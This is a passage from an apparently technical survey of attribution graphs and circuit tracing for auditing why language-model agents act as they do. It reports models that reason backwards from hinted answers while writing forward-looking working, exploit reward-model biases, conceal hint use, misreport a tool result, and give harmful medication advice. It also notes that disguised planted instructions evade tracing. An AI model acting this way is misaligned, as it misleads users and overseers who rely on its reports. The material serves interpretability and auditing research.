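A graph is useful only if we can interpret its parts. Neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, are hard to interpret because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If the graph showed that the memory activated a neuron that responds to both refunds and Portuguese verbs, we would learn little about how the model had interpreted the memory.

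Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Its units are called features, and it has far more of them than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Let *x*^ℓ be the model's list of numbers at a position in layer ℓ. The transcoder encodes it as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} \, x^{\ell}\right)$$

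The matrix *W*_enc turns the list into one number per feature, the feature's pre-activation. JumpReLU keeps this number if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP layer's output from the active features:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature thus reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes.

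The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. In one comparison, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, though. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics card, for a model with 9 billion parameters.

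### The replacement model

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one built for an 18-layer research model, on text where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement predicted the same token half the time.

That isn't good enough to explain a particular refund, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and normalization denominators (the numbers it uses to rescale its lists before each layer), and hold both fixed. They then add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction as a constant.

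The local replacement model then produces exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even if every transcoder feature were inactive, the logits would still match, because the error terms would supply the whole MLP output.

Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators also makes the interactions between features linear. A feature's effect on a later feature's pre-activation is then its activation times a fixed number, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction for a Gemma model that processes both images and text.

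### Nodes, edges and total influence

An attribution graph of this local model has four types of node.

| Node | What it represents | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | A token of the prompt | Outgoing only |
| Feature | A feature active at one position | Incoming and outgoing |
| Error | What the transcoder failed to reconstruct | Outgoing only |
| Output | The logit of a possible next token | Incoming only |

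The weight of an edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* is the fixed linear weight between the two. That weight adds up every route from *s* to *t* through the frozen attention heads and the connections that carry information past each layer. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, so they account for why it was active.

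An invented graph for the refund has four nodes: a token from the memory, a token from the customer's message, a feature for "refunds earn high ratings" and the logit of "refund". The memory token's edge to the feature is 6 and the message token's is −2, so the feature's pre-activation is 4, which we assume is above its threshold. The feature's edge to the logit is also 4, and the message token has a direct edge of 1 to the logit, so the logit is 5.

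A token can influence the output along many paths, and Ameisen and colleagues combine them into one number. They take the absolute value of every edge, then divide so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the example, the feature gets 0.75 of its input from the memory and 0.25 from the message, while the logit gets 0.8 from the feature and 0.2 directly from the message. Let *A* be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, *A*³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

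$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The graph has no loops, so the sum ends after a finite number of terms. In this example it ends after *A*², and the row of *B* for the refund's logit contains the totals below.

| Source | One step | Two steps | Total influence on "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory token | 0 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Message token | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.4 |
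| Feature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

This gives every input token a score, and we can score a whole cue by adding up its tokens' scores. The two tokens' scores add up to 1 here, but the total would be lower if error nodes supplied some of the input. The feature's 0.8 isn't added to this total, because the feature only passes on what it received from the tokens.

Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. The message adds 1 to the logit directly and subtracts 2 through the feature, so it makes the refund less likely overall, despite its influence of 0.4. An operator who wants to know whether a cue made the refund more likely has to check the signed edges.

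Even the signed edges don't always predict the effect of removing an input, because the linear account holds only while the same features stay active. According to the edges, the memory contributes 6 to the logit. But without the memory, the feature's pre-activation would be −2, so the feature would switch off and the logit would fall by only 4, from 5 to 1.

Total influence also determines which parts of the graph people see. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, but that can still be hundreds, with tens of thousands of edges between them. They then group by hand the features with similar roles into "supernodes" and draw a simpler diagram from these.

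### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph for that token, three main paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its initial in the right position, such as D at the start of the completion. Those features in turn activate "say DAG" features, which raise the token's logit. Other features represent being inside an acronym, and one group represents the N already being there.

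A removal test would presumably also find that the three words matter. The graph adds that the model used each one for a letter in a particular position. It also shows why several features belong together. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter mattered here.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model by multiplying their activations by −1. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as expected from the graph. The "say DA" features weakened when either "Digital" or "Analytics" was suppressed. Suppressing the feature for the letter A had little effect on the final logit at this strength, but multiplying its activation by −5 did have an effect. The researchers suggest that the effect at −1 was weak partly because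 this group had only one feature, while the group for D had six.

The graph attributes almost no influence to "National". Ameisen and colleagues think the word mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention can't show.

### A hinted answer

The memory in the shop's context might shape the reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a hint shaped Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working on a maths problem. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. The model can't compute this cosine directly, and the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In its working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to exactly 4. The true value is about 0.755, with the angle in radians.

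The graph for the intermediate value shows that the model worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that would produce it, although its written working goes forwards from the cosine to the answer. Features for the "4" in the hint combine with features for "5" and "divide by 5" to activate a feature group for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promotes the digit 8. The "5" features draw on both the problem and the model's own phrase about multiplying by 5.

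Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing each group of features, which made the groups further along the path less active. Suppressing the groups for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the number in the hint, and the model's working consistently ended at the new number. In a comparison problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, changing the hint did not change the result.

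Changing the hint is an ordinary replacement test. It shows that the hint controlled the answer, without the need for a graph, but it doesn't show how. The model could have ignored its own working and copied the 4 at the end, or it could have chosen working that led to the 4. The graph and the suppressions support the second explanation. They don't explain why the model attended to the hint at all, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the problem with a clear guess about what they would find. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) has since applied circuit tracing, the procedure that produces these graphs, to selected tokens of a model's written reasoning.

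A cue can also be something few readers would think of as a reason, such as a prompt's layout. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. A feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, but on only one of the same texts without that layout. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the task itself. When the researchers suppressed the bias-related features, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. Removing the layout might have shown that it affected the output, but not that the model associated it with the biases of reward models.

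### Testing a graph by suppressing and injecting features

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis about the model's mechanism, because it describes the local replacement model and the original model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues test one such hypothesis on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has one path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

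Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and injected California features, which they had found by tracing the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the suppression alone, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the state whose features the researchers injected.

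Some results that seem to confirm an attribution graph are nearly automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature 1 activating feature 2, which activates feature 3. The edge between the first two measures a fixed linear effect, and suppressing feature 1 with attention frozen acts through that same effect, so feature 2 has to weaken. Checking whether feature 3 and the output then change as predicted is the real test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

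The researchers also choose the strength of an intervention by trial and error. They often have to push features to negative values that the features would never normally take, because setting them to zero has too little effect. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism. The cases they published are also successes, and they estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

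### Open tools

Anthropic released a library that computes attribution graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People can generate and view the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, without installing software. The first supported models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, both far smaller than the models behind most agents.

Groups at EleutherAI and Goodfire also built their own versions, according to a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations. These replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma 2 2B also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with shortcuts. The review calls the graphs "execution traces" because each one shows how a model handled a single prompt. A graph for 57 + 39 doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general, and a graph of one refund wouldn't show how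 the agent generally handles refunds. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a more recent library for cross-layer transcoders and their graphs.

Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), traced influence through open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that such work on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, partly because few transcoders exist for them. They also discuss behaviours that no single token reveals, such as refusal. A researcher could find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing and trace influence back from it, though few have tried. For the shop's agent, a simpler target would be the refund's logit minus the lookup's. Both logits are linear in their incoming edges, so we can subtract one set of edges from the other.

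### Graphs built from neurons

Researchers can avoid training a transcoder by building the graph from neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that graphs of MLP neurons can perform as well as graphs of sparse autoencoder features while using equally few parts. This weakens the case against neurons, although a neuron can still have several unrelated meanings.

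*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result and also automates the interpretation. It alters only the backward pass, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that also treats attention weights as fixed. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits. The method then describes each neuron with two lists, one showing how much each input token contributed to its activation and the other showing how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. This partly deals with the problem of mixed meanings, since the lists describe what a neuron did on the prompts under study rather than everything it responds to.

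An algorithm groups neurons with similar lists, and a language model writes candidate descriptions of each group. Another model predicts the lists from each description, which is scored by how well the predictions correlate with the real values. On groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. But each automatic description was the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also aims to reduce the manual work of grouping and labelling.

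Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, switching off a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. In their second case, which is closer to an audit, a user who has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and says there is no time to check. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 variants of this prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups, then switched off or doubled a group's activations while the model answered the original prompt. Without any intervention, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of answers.

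| Label of the neuron group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |

The second group responds to the word "ridiculous", so the results suggest that the user's complaint helped to produce the dangerous advice. Across the variants, prompts in which this group had a higher attribution score tended to produce more harmful answers. This correlation of 0.71 supports the same conclusion, and measuring it required no change to the model's internals. The effect of switching off the first group is harder to interpret, because 21% of the resulting answers were incoherent.

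The third group's label is misleading. Switching these neurons off eliminated harmful advice from the 50 answers sampled, but it should have made such advice more common if they steered the model towards safety. The label may be misleading partly because Arora and colleagues traced only the start of the reply, and the harmful advice comes later. An auditor who read the labels without running the interventions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this group.

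## What attribution graphs leave untraced

Some of the influence in an attribution graph starts from error nodes rather than the prompt. These nodes stand for what the transcoder missed and have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. The operator of the online shop might see that an error node raised the logit of "refund", but not whether that influence came from the memory, the policy or the customer's message.

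### How much the error nodes hold

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the largest transcoder they trained on their 18-layer research model. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features, but its error was 21.7%.

A fairly small error in each layer can leave much more of a graph untraced, because influence passes through several nodes on its way to the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use two scores. The completeness score is the share of important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node.

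Suppose a token activates one feature, that feature activates a second, and the second raises a logit. If error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of these three steps, the completeness score is 0.9, because every node gets 90% of its input from known sources. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

The following scores come from graphs of a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone".

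| Type of transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal, but paths are longer with per-layer transcoders, so more influence is lost. With the average path lengths from the earlier comparison, losing 20% at each of 2.3 steps would leave about 0.60 of the influence, and losing 22% at each of 3.7 steps would leave about 0.40. Both are close to the replacement scores. An operator who wants to know which cue influenced the refund should look at the replacement score, because a graph can have a high completeness score even when many of its paths never reach the prompt.

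Graphs made with the library *CLT-Forge* for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B have had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These are much better than the scores in the table, but the models are small, and the scores depend on the prompts.

Attribution graphs leave far more untraced on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspelt words, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to any of those words. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because its training data included little text like this. This is a serious problem for audits because someone who plants an instruction in an email may disguise it in the same way.

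### How far the untraced share could change a ranking

Suppose error nodes hold 0.39 of the total influence in a graph of the refund (an invented figure). The replacement score is then 0.61.

| Cue | Traced influence | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.69 |
| Policy | 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Customer's message | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.48 |

The low end of each range is the cue's traced influence, which assumes that none of the error nodes' activity came from that cue. The high end adds 0.39, which assumes that all of it did. The ranges overlap, so the graph doesn't establish that the memory had more influence than the policy. If the policy accounts for 0.25 of the error nodes' 0.39 and the memory for 0.10, the policy's total share is 0.47 and the memory's is 0.40. The customer's message could also have had the largest share.

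We can sometimes narrow these ranges by looking at where the error nodes are. Information never moves backwards through the text, so an error node before the policy can't contain anything from it. If the policy comes after the memory, and 0.32 of the error nodes' influence comes from positions before the policy, then the policy's share is at most 0.22 + 0.07, or 0.29. That is less than the memory's traced 0.30, so the memory must have the larger share. Error nodes at the last position don't help, because every cue could have contributed to them.

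The ranges also apply only to total influence, which ignores direction. An error node might carry an effect of the memory that makes the refund less likely, and this effect might be larger than the one we traced. To find out whether the memory encouraged the refund, we can remove the memory and run the original model again, which avoids the transcoder's errors.

### What the errors might contain

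Ameisen and colleagues attribute the errors partly to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents. Larger transcoders leave less error, although the gains shrink as size increases.

There is also evidence that such errors contain information the model needs. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which also had error nodes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream (the running list of numbers at each position) severely disrupted the model. The circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, where 1 means that a circuit performs as well as the whole model when everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. Some of the disruption may have come from the unusual activity that removal creates, and we can't tell from the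 result whether the errors hold missing concepts or complicated combinations of known ones.

A graph is weak evidence that the model did not consider something, because features may be missing. Lindsey and colleagues looked for signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, and found features for the planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. Likewise, if no feature for customer ratings appears in the graph of the refund, the agent may still have acted to get a high rating.

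### What researchers remove to make a graph readable

Pruning adds to the untraced share because researchers count the nodes they remove as errors. Ameisen and colleagues compared several pruning thresholds, each roughly the share of influence they kept, on a prompt that the research model completes with an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
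| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

A cue missing from a pruned graph may have had a small influence rather than none. The hand-drawn diagrams in publications leave out still more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the computation these diagrams cover, because the diagrams omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". In an audit, these parts could matter most, because a feature for "this is a customer-service task" might carry the influence of the system prompt, including its definition of success. The operator can avoid missing such influence by calculating each cue's total influence before pruning and using the pruned graph only as a reading aid.

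Long contexts may force researchers to leave out nodes before they calculate anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces back from at most 7,500 features per graph, because larger graphs don't fit well in memory. At 235 active features per token, as in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 10,000-token agent history would contain about 2.35 million active features, of which 7,500 is about 0.3%. The most influential features come first, so the graph would lose less than 99.7% of the influence, but the loss could still be large.

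Higher coverage doesn't necessarily make a graph much better at predicting interventions. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) grouped the features in a graph of the Dallas question for Gemma 2 2B, using rules based on the words each feature responds to across several related prompts. They compared this graph with one that people had labelled by hand.

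To test the groups of features, the researchers asked the model the same question about a city in each of the other 49 states. Each time, they suppressed the features for that state, strengthened the ones from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model answered "Austin".

| Groups for the Dallas graph | Features | Completeness score | Replacement score | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
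| By hand | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |
| By rules | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |

The groups made by rules covered much more of the graph but redirected the answer only slightly more often. Random features never redirected it. Choosing the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of meaning, worked in only 6 of 49 cases, probably because some of these, such as those for "capital", play the same role whichever state the question is about.

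Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, Birardi and Paulo didn't freeze attention during these interventions, which makes the successes more convincing. But they tried several combinations of features and strengths for each pair and counted the best result. The success rate also varied a lot by topic, at 72.8% across all pairs of states but 18.9% for questions about the painter of a picture.

### Why the model attended to a cue

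An attribution graph can show that information moved from the memory to the last position, but not why a head attended to the memory, because the graph freezes attention. A cue that works only by directing attention therefore receives no attribution, as probably happened with "National" in the acronym graph.

In the AND model, freezing attention can hide a cue's effect completely. Suppose a head moves the record of past refunds from the memory to the last position only if the system prompt defines success as a high rating. The head's contribution to the refund is *md*, where *m* is the information in the memory and *d* is the attention weight, which is 1 if the definition is present and 0 if it isn't. The graph freezes *d* at 1, which reduces the contribution to *m*, so it assigns 1 to the memory and 0 to the definition. Yet removing either one would stop the refund. The graph correctly shows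 where the information came from, but a score of 0 doesn't mean the definition played no part.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". In one, a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". Its graph traces the answer back to features on option B but doesn't explain how the model identified that option as correct. Graphs of an agent's tool choice may have the same gap. If an agent calls a refund function, the graph might trace the call back to the function's name in the list of tools without explaining why the agent chose it.

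Frozen attention is less of a problem when the question is where the model got a piece of information. If a reservation number appears in both the customer's message and a tool result, the operator may only want to know which copy the model used. A graph can trace the number back to its source through the attention heads of the original run, provided that error nodes don't interrupt the path.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

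Four months after the original method, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain the attention weights too. The method starts from the attention score, which a head computes by comparing the query at one position with the key at another. Softmax then turns the score into a weight.

If we write the numbers at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

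$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK} \, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i b_j \left( v_i^{\top} W_{QK} \, v_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here *x*_q and *x*_k are the lists of numbers at the query and key positions, *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the activations of their features, each *v* is the direction that represents a feature, and *W*_QK is a matrix that combines the head's learned query and key weights. Each term is a QK attribution.

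For example, the last position might have a feature for "seek a high rating" with an activation of 2, and the memory might have one for "refund that earned a high rating" with an activation of 3. If the head's weight for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. We could then trace the first feature back to the definition of success, which received no credit in the ordinary graph.

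The researchers also have to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. This is hard with cross-layer transcoders, because information can pass through many sequences of heads between two distant features. If each layer has 32 heads and one path around them, there are about 39 million routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training a sparse autoencoder for every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But the effects that pass through the MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

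In the question about World War II, this method found a fairly small set of heads that attend to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C, which changed the model's answer.

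They then tried to find out why these features were active on "1945". These features received input from other features for the end of World War II, both at that position and in the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from the question. So explaining the attention didn't give a complete path from the question to the answer.

A comparison can also depend almost entirely on which attention heads are active. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer received strong input from features at the "banana" token, and the small differences between these inputs didn't explain the opposite answers.

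Different heads carried the information in the two cases. Features for "yellow" and "banana" together raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" had the opposite effect. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one only in these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The shop's agent may compare a parcel's delay with the ten-day rule in a similar way. If so, an ordinary graph could show the same inputs for a parcel that qualifies for a refund and one that doesn't.

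### What QK attributions still leave out

QK attributions explain attention scores, but softmax converts those scores into weights, and each position's weight depends on the scores of all the others. If the memory and the policy both have a score of 3 and there are no other positions, each gets half the weight. If the policy's score falls to 0, the memory's weight rises to about 95%, although its own score hasn't changed. A cue that lowers the policy's score would therefore increase attention to the memory without appearing in the explanation of the memory's score. The method calculates scores for every position, but researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

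Many models also adjust queries and keys according to their positions in the text. This positional information isn't in the features, so the method as described could miss why a model attends to the latest of several similar log entries. The number of terms is also a difficulty, since 200 active features at each of two positions produce 40,000 pairs for a single head.

Interventions on attention are hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To make the model give generic aunts' names instead, Kamath and colleagues had to stop roughly 3–10% of all heads from recognizing "Sally" as the name of an aunt. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

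Researchers suspect that when one attention head stops attending, a later head takes over, which they call the "hydra head" effect. If so, intervening on one head may have no effect even though the model used that head in the original run. This would be a case of pre-emption. Freezing the other heads holds them to their original behavior, much as Halpern's modified definition of causation holds other facts fixed as they actually were. This is a better test of what produced the answer, while leaving the other heads free tests whether the answer would have changed.

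### Cues that act by suppressing something

A cue can also lead to an action by keeping a feature inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and that features for familiar names suppress them. To understand why the model answers a question, perhaps with a made-up answer, we may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, so they omit this part of the explanation.

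Suppose the shop's model has a feature for "check the policy first". The customer's complaint adds 5 to the feature's pre-activation, and the memory subtracts 6. The total of −1 is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Without the memory, the feature would be active and would lower the refund's logit by 4. A removal test would reveal this effect, but the graph would contain no path for it. An investigator relying on the graph could wrongly conclude that the memory had no effect on the refund.

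Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they know which one to look for, but a large transcoder has tens of millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search to features that were active in at least one of a pair of prompts, such as one about the basketball player Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin. For the shop, we could compare the original run with one that lacks the memory and examine the features that are active only in the second. The second prompt determines what we can find, as the baseline does for integrated gradients. If it lacked only the policy, the memory might still suppress the feature.

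### The same output through a different mechanism

The local replacement model produces the same logits as the original model but may compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps.

Cross-layer transcoders may be particularly prone to omitting intermediate steps. Training penalizes active features, so a transcoder can incur a smaller penalty by using one early feature that writes to every later layer than by reproducing a chain of features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, found that in a small logical model whose true mechanism was known, these transcoders could represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations.

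Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible case in a language model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer transcoders contains a path through seven steps of "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaces with features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, as the per-layer graph does. If they reinforce each other in the original model too, the cross-layer graph is less faithful.

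Shorter paths also tend to raise the replacement score because error nodes can contribute at fewer steps, so a high score is not evidence that the steps are right. In the refund example, a graph might correctly show that the memory mattered but omit the intermediate step in which the model treated past refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The operator would then miss the information that a graph is supposed to add to a removal test.

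To check the steps, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, that would put about three-quarters of pairs of effects in the right order. The correlation ignores whether an effect was positive or negative. The researchers also held attention fixed, so the test doesn't cover errors from frozen attention. Total influence also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges or the strength of a feature's activation.

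A second test applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes. Only one layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

Over later layers, the changes predicted by the local replacement model gradually diverged in direction from the actual changes, and their sizes became badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalization denominators, which normally keep the numbers in each layer from growing too large. Its predictions are therefore most reliable for effects a few layers away, but a cue's influence on an action may pass through the whole model.

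Interventions in published examples can succeed despite these results because they usually change whole groups of features and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. Researchers also choose the layer at which the intervention has the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test even if it gives the wrong size for many individual effects. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but this is a judgement of usefulness, not a measure of accuracy. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

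### Graphs in use in 2026

Researchers have extended circuit tracing to other kinds of models while keeping its treatment of attention. The graph defined in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* includes tokens, active features and outputs but no error nodes, which makes it harder to judge how much is missing. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. It also tests the replacement model on 512 prompts without error terms, which would otherwise hide the transcoders' mistakes.

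In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. The model got 98% of answers right with hints and 38% without, so removing the hints is enough to show that they mattered. They then used cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to look for unusual activity in the retrained one. Unlike tracing a complete path, this doesn't require the transcoders to reconstruct everything the retrained model does.

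Anthropic also used attribution graphs in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model called a tool to solve a maths problem. The correct answer was 491. The tool returned 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive the user.

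The graph showed two competing influences on the number the model reported. Attention to the tool result promoted 492, but the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and attention to that calculation had the stronger effect. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this calculation rather than from an intention to deceive. The graph used crosscoders, which reconstruct a model's activity across several layers, instead of the original cross-layer transcoders.

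The evidence about the two cues is more convincing than the evidence about intention. A graph can show that the user's problem contributed more than the tool result, but a deception feature missing from the graph could have been pruned or hidden in an error node. Deception features did become active just after the model wrote 491. A version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe internal activity in words also described a deceptive response at that point. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognizing the discrepancy after writing the number.

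Anthropic reports no intervention on the two paths in this case. One test would be to suppress the features for the earlier answer and check whether the model then reports 492. Another would be to change the maths problem but keep the tool result at 492. If the model then reported the answer to the new problem as the tool's output, that would support the claim that its own calculation overrides the tool.

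## Tests on the actions of agents

Researchers tested most attribution methods on short texts and single predictions, but an agent's action usually follows a long history. In the runs that Liu and colleagues collected, a typical action followed 23 steps, 19 of which were not part of the annotated explanation. The agent may also have passed a cue on through its own reasoning, or repeated the same order number in several tool calls, so that removing one copy does not change the action. The model is also often closed, which rules out most methods that need access to its internals.

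Long actions cause a further problem when a method sums the changes in log-probability over all tokens. Suppose the shop's agent writes a 200-token reply along with the refund, and an old log in the memory raises the log-probability of each token by 0.01 because the reply copies the log's tone. The log scores 2. A policy line that raises the probability of the token "refund" from 0.4 to 0.9 scores only 0.81, though it influenced the decision far more.

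### Adding the history back one component at a time

Qian and colleagues designed a method for such histories that works in two stages. They score whole components, such as a tool result or a user's message, and then score the sentences inside the components that matter most. For the components, they take the action *a* that the agent eventually produced and compute its log-probability after each successive part of the history:

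$$\psi_i = \log P(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

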